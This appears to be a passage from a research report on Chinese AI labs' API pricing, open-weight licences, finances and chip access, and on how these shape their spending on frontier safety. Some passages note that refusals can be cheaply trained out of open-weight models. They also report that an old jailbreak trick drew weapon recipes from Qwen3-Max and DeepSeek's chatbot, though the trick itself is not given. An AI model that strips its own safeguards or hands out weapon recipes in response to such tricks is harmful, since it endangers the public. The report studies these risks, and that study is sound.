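CAICT's average for foreign models in 2026 was about 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times the Chinese figure. Both averages mix cheap and expensive models, and prices for individual models overlap much more than the averages suggest. The table gives the latest reported list prices, with yuan converted at about 6.8 to the dollar. The August prices for Google's and Anthropic's models come from 虎嗅网's *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026).

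| Model | Company | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.50 | October |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | MiniMax | 0.15 | 0.59 | November |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.60 | October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | DeepSeek | 0.30 | 1.20 | October |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 0.75 | 3.75 | August |
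| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | DeepSeek | 1.32 | 3.96 | October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 1.90 | 10.00 | November |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 2.00 | 10.00 | August |

A fair comparison also has to match models by ability. In the summer of 2026, three models scored about 60% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. At early August prices, Kimi K3 cost $1.59 per task, about nine times as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.18, while DeepSeek's V4-Flash cost $0.042. DeepSeek's price increase later that month would have raised V4-Flash's cost to between $0.13 and $0.21 at peak hours, close to Luna's. The Chinese discount among cheap models had therefore largely disappeared.

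Stronger Chinese models can still be much cheaper than OpenAI's. K3.1 Pro costs about a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra. By Moonshot's figures, it also beats Astra by 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. The comparison is less favorable per task, because Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro cost almost as much per task as K3 had, despite its lower list price. V4.1 Flash roughly matches GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, on some coding tests, and its off-peak output price in September was about a thirtieth of Sol's. It does worse than Sol on harder command-line tasks and on tests of knowledge.

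US companies have faced price pressure too. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic abandoned a planned 50% rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Both companies publish far more frontier-safety work than their Chinese rivals, so price competition alone doesn't stop a lab from doing such work. But they had more revenue to begin with, and the most expensive US models still sell at prices no Chinese lab can charge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, cost $50 per million output tokens in August.

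### Gross margins and safety budgets

The price war left some Chinese labs with thin gross margins, but it didn't push all of them into selling below cost. 虎嗅网 puts the margins of leading Chinese models' API businesses at 20% to 40%. MiniMax, which publishes its accounts, had a gross margin of 17.8% across its whole business in the first half of 2026.

Revenue per token is a poor guide to these margins, and revenue per chip matters more to a lab that can't get enough chips. In September 2026 DeepSeek's models handled 58% of the tokens on Vercel AI Gateway, a service that connects developers to many models, but brought in only 6.6% of the fees. The other models earned about 20 times as much per token. Yet DeepSeek reportedly calculated in October that it could earn $38 per chip per hour at off-peak prices with its newest serving software. That is many times the $2.35 hourly rent of an H100,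 although DeepSeek may use more expensive chips and the calculation presumably assumes busy servers and paying customers.

Gross margins also don't determine how much a lab spends on research. MiniMax's gross profit for the half-year was about $21 million, which covered about 7% of the $297 million it spent on research and development. If MiniMax had charged all its customers 20% more and kept them, its gross profit would have roughly doubled but still covered only 15%. Its research budget depended mainly on what investors were willing to fund.

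Prices and margins don't show how much of such a budget goes to frontier safety. Scott Alexander estimates that serious dangerous-capability evaluations would cost $25 million. That is more than MiniMax's gross profit for the half-year but about 8% of its research and development spending, so MiniMax could have paid for the tests by giving up other research. DeepSeek also had a choice when V4.1 Flash lowered its costs. It could have kept its prices unchanged and spent the savings on safety staff, but it passed them on to customers, and OpenAI undercut its new price within two weeks.

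## How open weights limit what a lab can charge

Once a lab publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell the same model. The lab can't take the weights back, whereas it can reverse a price cut, as DeepSeek did in August 2026.

### How competition between hosts lowers the price

The developer of a closed model is its only seller, so it can raise the price until customers switch to a different model. If the weights are public, a cloud company can download them, run the model on its own servers and sell API access. This company, called a host, pays for chips, electricity and staff but not for training. If the developer charges much more than the running cost, a host can charge less and still make a profit. Hosts can then undercut each other, and the price falls towards the running cost.

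Suppose an open-weight model cost $100 million to train. Serving a million tokens costs the developer $1 and the most efficient outside host $1.20. If the developer charges much more than $1.20, it loses customers to that host, so it earns about 20 cents per million tokens and must sell 500 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. If the model were closed and customers would pay $3, the developer would earn $2 per million tokens and need to sell only 50 trillion.

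In practice, prices can stay above running costs for a while. Hosts that are short of chips can't serve every customer who wants a lower price, and some customers pay extra for speed or reliability.

### DeepSeek V4-Pro at 17 hosts

DeepSeek publishes V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone sell access to the model without paying DeepSeek. In June 2026, before DeepSeek raised its prices, no outside host matched what it charged. Token Monopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, an unofficial price tracker, compared what 15 hosts would charge a customer who sends 150 million input tokens and receives 30 million output tokens a month. DeepSeek charged $91, and the cheapest outside host, Baidu, charged $160. According to leaked notes of a meeting with investors, cited by 虎嗅网, Liang Wenfeng said that third parties could not get their costs as low as DeepSeek's.

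After the August increase, other companies selling the model could undercut DeepSeek's prices. The table compares the same customer's bill at the prices in DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* and at two offers from OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page in late November, when 17 companies sold the model there. The bills exclude discounts for cached input.

| Seller of V4-Pro | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Monthly bill |
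|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, peak hours | 1.32 | 3.96 | $317 |
| Outside host with the lowest input price | 0.10 | 5.00 | $165 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak | 0.66 | 1.98 | $158 |
| Outside host with the lowest output price | 0.58 | 1.74 | $139 |

The cheapest of these offers is 56% below DeepSeek's peak price but only 12% below its off-peak price. Peak hours cover the Chinese working day, 35 hours a week, so a customer in New York would mostly pay the lower rate. DeepSeek also charges less than that host for cached input, which narrows the gap further for customers who keep resending the same text. So DeepSeek could raise its price to roughly what other companies need to charge, but not much higher.

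Customers on OpenRouter seem to avoid the expensive offers. Seven of the 21 offers charged DeepSeek's peak output price of $3.96, and together they handled only 12% of the model's tokens. But OpenRouter considers price by default when it chooses a host, so its traffic probably responds to price more than DeepSeek's direct customers do.

### Why Chinese labs publish weights anyway

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company released the next ones with open weights, according to the technology blog Interconnected. Programmers in the US then found the open models good and cheap, and by July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times. A closed Kimi might have earned more per token, but from far fewer customers.

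Open weights also help with trust, because a foreign bank that won't send its data to a Chinese company can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Researchers at the labs gain standing among their peers abroad, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, and this presumably helps with recruitment. Once some labs give away good models, the others find it hard to hold theirs back. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, so a lab that closes its model gives customers a reason to try another company's.

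When chips are scarce, a lab loses less revenue by releasing its weights. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch because it couldn't serve everyone, so it could not have made some of the sales that went to outside hosts. An analyst quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says that publishing the weights gives a lab the use of computing capacity that other companies have paid for.

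The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since its 2017 development plan. Meinhardt and colleagues find that it has mostly created good conditions for open source, with few direct subsidies, and that DeepSeek rose with little or no state support. The China Media Project, a research group on Chinese media and politics, thinks China cannot retreat from open source because Xi Jinping has promised other countries more of it. But Meinhardt and colleagues think a serious AI incident could lead the government to quickly restrict open releases.

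### Charging for open models

Labs that give away their weights have to recover training costs elsewhere. Alibaba hopes that Qwen users will rent its cloud servers. Zhipu earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from customers who pay it to set up and support models on their own machines. In 2026 several labs also began to charge companies that host their models.

Moonshot's 2025 licence for its K2 model asked large commercial users only to display the model's name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the K3 licence goes much further. A company that sells access to K3 must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months. This threshold counts revenue from all sources, so a large cloud provider needs an agreement before it sells any access to K3, while a start-up whose only revenue is $19 million from K3 doesn't.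 Moonshot exempts companies that use the model only internally.

Moonshot is asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from Kimi K3, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* (2026). Those talks were still at an early stage in late August, but some smaller hosts have already signed revenue-sharing deals. If cloud providers sold $1 billion of Kimi services a year and Moonshot received 20%, it would collect $200 million without paying for the chips that served those customers. Moonshot would lose bargaining power as soon as a rival released a similar model on easier terms.

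K3's licence may bring Moonshot a share of the hosts' revenue, but it doesn't let Moonshot set their prices. In June 2026, 13 of 18 outside hosts charged less than Moonshot for the older K2.5, which had a looser licence, by as much as 35%, according to Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.5 API providers*. When K3's weights came out in July, most hosts charged the same as Moonshot, $3 for input and $15 for output. Wallstreetcn saw this as a sign that Moonshot was managing its sales channels, though it found no evidence of a price agreement. But many of V4-Pro's hosts also copy DeepSeek's list price, though they owe DeepSeek nothing. By mid-November the lowest K3 output price on OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page was $9.50, 37% below Moonshot's, perhaps partly because Moonshot had by then released the cheaper K3.1 Pro.

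Other labs have chosen different terms. Alibaba kept some of its best models, including Qwen3-Max, on its own cloud. It published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, but companies with more than $50 million in revenue need permission to sell access to it or to build coding and office assistants on it. A smaller model from the same generation stayed free for everyone. MiniMax banned all unlicensed commercial use of its M2.7 model in April, then relaxed the terms two months later for M3. Tencent, StepFun and DeepSeek still release strong models without such conditions. The new licences had produced little confirmed income by late August, and few companies in China are large enough to be affected by them. 虎嗅网 reports that SiliconFlow, the country's largest independent host, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025.

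### How openness changes the return on safety work

A lab that runs its own model can watch for dangerous requests and block the people who send them. When the China Media Project tried to get weapon recipes from several chatbots in late 2025, OpenAI closed the testers' accounts after one prompt. DeepSeek has what it calls a "risk control system" around its own service, but people who download the model can run it without that system, and DeepSeek can't see what they ask.

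A developer can't withdraw an open model. DeepSeek moved its own API from the April version of V4-Pro to a new one in August, but 12 companies were still selling the April version on OpenRouter in mid-November. If DeepSeek had discovered a dangerous ability in it, these companies might have agreed to stop selling it, but people with private copies could have kept using it.

Users can also remove a model's refusals. A model learns to refuse by training on examples of requests it should turn down. Anyone with the weights can train it a little further on examples in which it complies, using far less compute than the original training. Meinhardt and colleagues cite investigations that found the political censorship in Chinese models fairly easy to remove. Refusals to help with weapons are probably no harder to remove, since developers train both into the model in much the same way.

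Money spent on refusals, filters and monitoring buys less protection when the weights are public. These safeguards still stop casual misuse through the lab's own app, but the people most determined to cause harm can avoid them. In the model of how a lab divides its chips, this lowers the value of such safety work, and a lab might rationally do less of it even if chips were plentiful. Other safety work keeps its value. Alignment training improves how the model behaves for every user who doesn't deliberately undo it, and interpretability research can be applied to later models.

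Dangerous-capability evaluations should be more valuable when a lab releases a model's weights, because the lab can act on the results only before release. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has an ability that would cause $10 million of harm a month, and that a test would reveal it. If the model is closed and the developer would notice and fix the problem after two months, testing before launch prevents an expected $1 million of harm. If the weights are public and people use the model for two years, testing prevents an expected $12 million. A $2 million test is then worth its cost only for the open model.

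By this argument, open release can make testing more valuable to the public. It can also make testing less valuable to the lab, because harm done with a downloaded model is hard to trace back to the lab that released it. A careful lab would test more before an open release, but one that counts only its own losses might test less.

Zhipu acted more like the careful lab when it staged the release of GLM-5.3. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company missed its own date for the weights and published them on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. Zhipu may have hesitated because, by its own figures, the model's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 in one generation.

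The delay may have cost Zhipu less than it seems, because no outside host could undercut it for those two weeks. Moonshot also sold K3 only through its own platform for 11 days before it released the weights. A short delay before an open release can therefore serve profit as well as safety. Zhipu's licence is better evidence of concern about misuse. Hosts that belong to a group with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Zhipu security review before selling the model, and Zhipu asks for no share of the revenue. But the rule covers only the largest cloud companies, and it won't stop a criminal from misusing a private copy.

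Revenue-sharing contracts could restore some oversight too. To collect its share, Moonshot needs to know how many tokens a host sells, although Wallstreetcn reports that the large clouds had not agreed on what usage data Moonshot would get. Hosts can also pass conditions on to their customers. Databricks, a US data company, forbids its customers to use Kimi models to build competing AI systems, and a contract could also forbid dangerous uses. Interconnected adds that such deals make it easier for the US government to restrict Moonshot, which gives the company more to lose from a scandal.

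### Closed Chinese models and open models elsewhere

Open release is probably not the main reason for Chinese models' weak safeguards, because a test by the China Media Project suggests that closed models' safeguards are no better. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max gave detailed weapon recipes in response to a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had since blocked. Alibaba could filter every request to this model and update it at any time, and it has far more money than the start-ups. DeepSeek's chatbot failed the same test on the company's own website, where its risk control system was presumably running. These were a few informal trials, but they show that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neglected safeguards that open release does not weaken.

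Developers outside China provide mixed evidence on whether releasing open weights weakens safety work. Meta and Mistral, which have also released open weights, get low safety grades even though they can easily buy advanced chips, which is consistent with openness having such an effect. OpenAI, however, still tested for misuse before it published the weights of two models in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking to find out what a malicious user could achieve. But OpenAI earns its money from closed models and already had the staff and methods for such tests, so its example is weak evidence of what a lab that depends on open models for its income would do.

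## Revenue, losses and investor money in the labs' accounts

People who call Chinese labs' margins thin often confuse gross margin, operating loss and the cash a lab has to spend. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. A company has an operating loss if its revenue doesn't cover that cost plus research, marketing and administration. A start-up with a low margin and a large loss can keep spending as long as investors supply the cash.

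Suppose a lab sells $100 million of tokens a year and pays $80 million to serve them, so its gross margin is 20%. It also spends $250 million a year on research and $50 million on everything else, so its annual operating loss is $280 million. With $1 billion from investors, it can cover that loss for about three and a half years. Doubling the gross margin to 40% would add only about three months, while another $1 billion from investors would double the time.

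### Zhipu and MiniMax in the first half of 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax have had to publish accounts since their listings in January. In their prospectuses, they promised investors research more than profits. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* notes that both companies described themselves primarily as foundation model developers, although MiniMax also had apps that made money, and raises the possibility that they did so to win support for costly research.

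The table uses Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's announcement of the same name (2026). Zhipu's figures are converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar, the rate in its announcement. MiniMax doesn't report an operating loss, so the one here is calculated using Zhipu's method.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
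| Gross profit | $37 million | $21 million |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Gross margin by business line | API 24.6%; agents for companies 35.6%; general-purpose models, mostly on customers' own machines, 42.3% | No breakdown |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Pay for all staff | $72 million | $69 million |
| Compute's part of research spending | Not stated | Not stated |
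| Operating loss | $319 million | $326 million |
| Net loss | $308 million | $358 million |
| Cash and financial investments on 30 June | $670 million | $1,323 million |
| Money raised in July, after costs | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Line for safety | None | None |

Zhipu's gross margin fell by about half from 50% a year earlier because its sales shifted towards its API, not because of the price war. API sales grew from 15% to 87% of revenue, and they earn a lower margin than installing models for customers used to. The margin on the API business itself rose from just below zero to 24.6%, and Zhipu's total gross profit more than doubled.

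MiniMax's margin rose from 12.1% in the first half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026, but it has fallen since the second half of 2025. CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026) gives a margin of 25.4% for all of 2025, which implies about 34% in the second half. API and business sales, which may have lower margins than MiniMax's apps, grew eightfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

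Neither MiniMax nor Zhipu discloses how much of its research spending goes to compute, but their total pay limits how much could go to staff. Even if every employee worked in research, pay would make up only about 23% of research spending at either company. The remaining 77% or more goes to computing, data and outside services. Most of that is probably compute, since MiniMax attributes the rise in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training. At Zhipu, research spending rose by 537 million yuan in a year while total pay fell slightly.

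Research also accounts for almost all of the operating losses. Without it, Zhipu would have come within about $2 million of breaking even for the half-year, and MiniMax within about $30 million. Neither company can simply stop doing research, because it would soon lose customers to labs that kept improving their models. But the size of each loss mostly reflects how much research the company chose to do with its investors' money.

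The net loss can be even more misleading. MiniMax's was $1.87 billion in 2025, according to CnTechPost, but only $251 million after adjustments. Most of the difference came from an accounting rule for preferred shares. Before its listing, MiniMax counted the preferred shares held by investors as debt because it might have had to buy them back. When the company's value rose, so did this debt, and MiniMax recorded the increase as a loss although no money left the company.

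These shares became ordinary shares at the listing. Zhipu had a similar item. Both companies reported smaller net losses in the first half of 2026 than a year before, partly because these items disappeared. But their adjusted losses grew, by 12% at Zhipu and from $139 million to $293 million at MiniMax.

### How long the cash will last

If both companies kept losing money at the rate of the first half of 2026, Zhipu's cash after its July share sale would last about seven years and MiniMax's about five. Both will probably spend faster. Zhipu had used over 93% of the money from its listing by the end of June, according to *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), which it published under its former legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. It expects to spend the July money by the end of 2027, which would be about $1.3 billion every six months, or roughly four times its research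 spending in the first half of 2026.

Some of the cash also comes with obligations. By the end of June, Zhipu owed banks about $330 million. It had also prepaid 1.24 billion yuan, mainly for computing services, more than ten times the amount six months earlier. About $800 million of the money MiniMax raised in July came from convertible bonds, which it must repay in 2027 unless holders exchange them for shares.

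Still, both labs could easily pay for safety tests. Scott Alexander's estimate of $25 million is less than 1% of the money either lab had after July. It is harder to say whether they have money to spare, because that depends on how much they need to spend to keep up with rivals. Zhipu has none if it needs all $4 billion for that by the end of 2027, but it has a good deal to spare if it is spending quickly because investors offered the money.

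### Safety in the labs' reports to shareholders

Zhipu and MiniMax may spend money on safety even though their accounts have no separate line for it, since a safety researcher's pay would normally fall under research and development. Their announcements to shareholders give a little more information.

Zhipu devotes several pages to safety. It describes attacking its own models before release with help from outside security teams, asking outside specialists to assess high-risk abilities, and restricting the most sensitive hacking abilities to verified researchers, all of which is frontier-safety work. But much of the text is about finding flaws in other organizations' software. By the end of June, Zhipu and its partners had found 2,436 flaws in projects that included operating systems and web browsers. Fixing them protects users but doesn't make Zhipu's own models less dangerous, and Zhipu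 is also developing cybersecurity as a product.

Zhipu tells shareholders that, from a commercial perspective, "open-source and safety are not cost items". Safety testing costs money for salaries and chips, so the company presumably means that the work pays for itself. It argues that business customers rely on outside confirmation of a model's security when they decide whether to use it. This is a stronger reason to fund safety work that customers notice than to study loss of control.

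Zhipu said it would use the 27.2 billion yuan from its July share sale for research and development, including talent and computing; expansion and acquisitions; and working capital. It didn't mention safety. That same month, Tang Jie promised ten billion, presumably in yuan, for safety work, which is more than a third of what the sale raised. Zhipu could take this money out of the research budget or spread the spending over many years. But if it planned to spend a third of the proceeds on safety by the end of 2027, it would probably have told the buyers.

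MiniMax's review of its business and its outlook don't discuss safety at all. They concentrate on stronger models, lower serving costs and growth abroad.

### Moonshot's fundraising in 2026

Moonshot is still private, so its margins and losses are unknown, but reports of its funding rounds show how fast investors' money arrived.

| Reported | Amount raised | Valuation of the company |
|---|---|---|
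| Around January 2026 | $500 million | $4.3 billion |
| February | More than $700 million | More than $10 billion |
| May | $2 billion | More than $20 billion |
| July | More than $3.5 billion | $35 billion |

The first two rows come from CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion* (2026), which names Alibaba and Tencent among the investors in the February round. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026) reports that the venture arm of Meituan, a food-delivery company, led the round in May. *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* (Lv, 2026) reports that the July round exceeded expectations largely because of Silicon Valley's interest in Kimi K3.

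These rounds add up to at least $6.7 billion. Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) put the total for the year at about $7.5 billion by August. Stanciuc's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (2026) gives Moonshot's annualized revenue in June as $300 million. Annualized revenue is usually a recent month's recurring sales multiplied by 12, so the $7.5 billion from investors equals about 25 years of sales at June's rate.

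By October, Moonshot's valuation had reached $50 billion and it was aiming to list in early 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). A lab in this position may be short of chips, but it could very likely afford a safety team in 2026.

### Rhodium Group's study of AI financing

The broadest evidence on money in Chinese AI is Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, which the US research firm published in September 2026. It covers 13 companies:

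- Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu
- Huawei and the three big telecoms companies, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom
- Zhipu and MiniMax
- four data-center operators, GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei

Rhodium Group expects Chinese capital spending on AI (chips, servers and data centers) to reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure but only 15% to 20% of the US level. It isn't entirely clear which companies this total covers, because Rhodium names ByteDance's enlarged plans as the biggest contributor to the year's growth, but ByteDance isn't one of the 13 companies.

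The study also finds that the tech giants have less spare cash than before. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the money their operations bring in minus capital spending) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Their older businesses still bring in a lot of money, but their capital spending in those six months was 208 billion yuan. The combined free cash flow of five large US companies also fell, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

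*China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) reports the study's finding that revenue from AI models covers less than 8% of the year's capital spending. The percentage compares the annualized revenue of all Chinese models, about $10.7 billion, with $139 billion of spending on equipment that will last for several years, so it isn't a profit margin. Much of that equipment also serves cloud customers and other businesses whose revenue isn't in the $10.7 billion.

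The same calculation for the US gives a higher but still small percentage. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, puts annualized revenue at $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic. Together, that is about 13% of the roughly $800 billion that Rhodium Group expects the US to invest in data centers this year. Including other US labs' revenue would raise the percentage somewhat. In both countries, then, investors and older businesses are paying for most of the expansion.

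The absolute gap is much larger, because all Chinese models together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Huxiu's breakdown attributes about $4 billion to ByteDance, $2.4 billion to Alibaba, $1 billion to Moonshot, $0.8 billion to MiniMax and $0.5 billion to DeepSeek. Some of these figures are generous. At its pace in the first half of the year, MiniMax would make only $233 million in sales over 12 months, so $0.8 billion implies either very fast growth since then or a loose definition of revenue.

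A widely used product can also earn little revenue. ByteDance's Doubao has more than 200 million daily users but earns less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on shopping. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, has about four times as many users and earns an estimated 1 billion yuan a day from advertising.

### Loss-making labs with safety teams

A lab can fund safety work while running large losses, as the leading US labs did when they built their safety teams. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and published alignment and interpretability research for more than a year before it began selling its Claude models in March 2023. It had almost no revenue in that period, and its investors paid for the research. OpenAI was also losing money as it expanded its safety work. These labs had founders or early backers who wanted such research, which may have mattered more than their finances.

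The Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax had nearly the same research spending and operating losses in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax had about twice as much cash on 30 June. Yet Zhipu told shareholders about tests by outside security teams and restrictions on dangerous abilities, while MiniMax reported nothing similar. Money alone doesn't explain the difference in what they reported. Zhipu had a commercial reason to talk about security, and MiniMax may do similar work that it doesn't mention.

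Salaries are not much of an obstacle either. Zhipu's pay averages about $146,000 per employee a year. Hiring 20 safety researchers at twice that rate would cost about $6 million a year, or roughly 1% of its research spending. Their experiments would also need chips, and compute already takes up most of the research budget.

### Access to capital and investors' patience

The scarcity argument is stronger for future funding, because US labs can raise far more money than Chinese ones. According to figures Stan cites, private investors put $12.4 billion into Chinese AI in 2025 and $285.9 billion into US AI. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, says Chinese companies have access to a tenth of the funds available to US companies.

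The 2025 comparison is already out of date for the leading start-ups. The money Zhipu and MiniMax raised in July and Moonshot's funding rounds come to about $13.5 billion, more than the Chinese total for 2025, and DeepSeek's new round adds almost as much again. The totals aren't strictly comparable, since share sales by listed companies may not count as private investment. The US labs have still moved further ahead. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 alone, according to Global Neighbours' *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*, about nine times as much as Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot together.

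A lab with a ninth of its rival's money spends a larger share of its budget on the same tests and has less left for work that might not produce anything for years, such as interpretability research. This is a reason to expect Chinese labs to do less safety work than OpenAI, but not to expect them to do almost none.

Chinese labs also depend heavily on the stock market. Large US tech companies have borrowed to make up for falling cash flow, raising $163 billion in net debt in the first half of 2026. Rhodium Group finds that Chinese AI companies rely instead on share sales and bank loans, and expects state money to go mainly to chips. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, told the New York Times that limits on financing would probably matter more than chips in the long run.

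Zhipu raised $4 billion in July by selling shares equal to only about 4% of its enlarged share capital, and the sale was oversubscribed, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion*. But the STAR 50, an index of technology shares in Shanghai, fell 43% between late July and late November, Stan reports. Zhipu had been planning to raise another 15 billion yuan on that market.

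Investors may now want revenue sooner. Li (2026) writes in *Z.ai widens lead over MiniMax* that they have begun to ask which labs can turn spending on models into lasting sales. PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026) finds that investors' opportunities to cash out are recovering but remain selective and mostly domestic.

High valuations add to the pressure. At $50 billion, Moonshot is valued at about 50 times its annualized revenue of $1 billion, while Anthropic's valuation in the spring was about 20 times its revenue. If investors valued Moonshot at Anthropic's multiple, it would need $2.5 billion of revenue to keep its present valuation. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to put people and chips into whatever increases sales before the listing. Paying for a safety team would barely affect that goal, but delaying a launch could reduce sales in that period.

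This pressure is still mostly a prediction. Chinese labs' thin safety record goes back to years when they had much less money, and Moonshot and MiniMax have had only a few months to show how they will spend more. Moonshot's prospectus should give the first full account of its spending, and the company will have to disclose how it plans to use the money it raises from share buyers.

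## Export-controlled chips and the competition for compute inside a lab

Investors gave Chinese labs billions of dollars in 2026, but US law keeps the labs from spending that money on the best chips. A lab that can't get more chips has to divide the ones it has among serving customers, training new models, running experiments and doing safety work.

### US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) updated the rules a year later. Nvidia responded to each round with a weaker chip for China, first the H800 and then the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, these two models made up most of the roughly one million Nvidia chips that reached China legally in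 2024. In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and on more chipmaking equipment.

US export policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales, but in July it told Nvidia it would grant licences. Late in the year it approved sales of the H200, whose peak speed is more than six times the H20's. The following January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) caps shipments of each product to China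 and Macau at half the amount shipped to US customers.

The Chinese government came to restrict ByteDance's and Tencent's supply of H200s more than the US government did. In July 2026, a senior US Commerce official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although the US had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) explains that Beijing wanted companies to keep the chips outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers could grow. Regulators allowed shipments to Hong Kong, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that Hong Kong can't power them.

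Chinese companies could also rent US chips in other countries, because the controls covered shipping chips, not using them remotely. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sold Chinese customers computing power from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary was harder. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need a licence wherever they are.

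BIS has also restricted the remote rental of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

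The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 has about 15,800 units, so a data center's Chinese customers would reach the threshold with roughly 760 H100s between them. A Chinese lab could probably still rent a few hundred H100s from a data center with few other Chinese customers. A few hundred is far too few to train a flagship model, but plenty for many safety tests.

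### Compute at Chinese and US labs

Researchers compare stocks of different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two. ChinaTalk has published two estimates of China's total, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. One adds up chip shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and Western chips rented through the cloud, and the other adds up the work that Chinese AI companies and their customers need chips for.

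Most of the US figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the range for Google DeepMind comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. The figures for Zhipu and MiniMax are rough calculations from their accounts, made by assuming that all research spending apart from staff pay went on renting H100s at $2.35 an hour, the price in March 2026.

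| Who | H100-equivalents | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | All uses, end of 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 million to 2.5 million | All uses, end of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Probably over 1 million | All uses, end of 2025 |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | All uses, end of 2025 |
| China | 2.7 million to 2.8 million | All companies and uses |
| Zhipu | About 24,000 | Research only, first half of 2026 |
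| MiniMax | About 22,000 | Research only, first half of 2026 |

All of China has only about 60% more computing power than OpenAI had. OpenAI's computing power is about 70 times the figure for Zhipu, but this overstates the gap because Zhipu's figure leaves out the chips that serve its customers. But Zhipu and MiniMax must have spent some of the money on data and outside services, so they probably had fewer research chips than the table shows.

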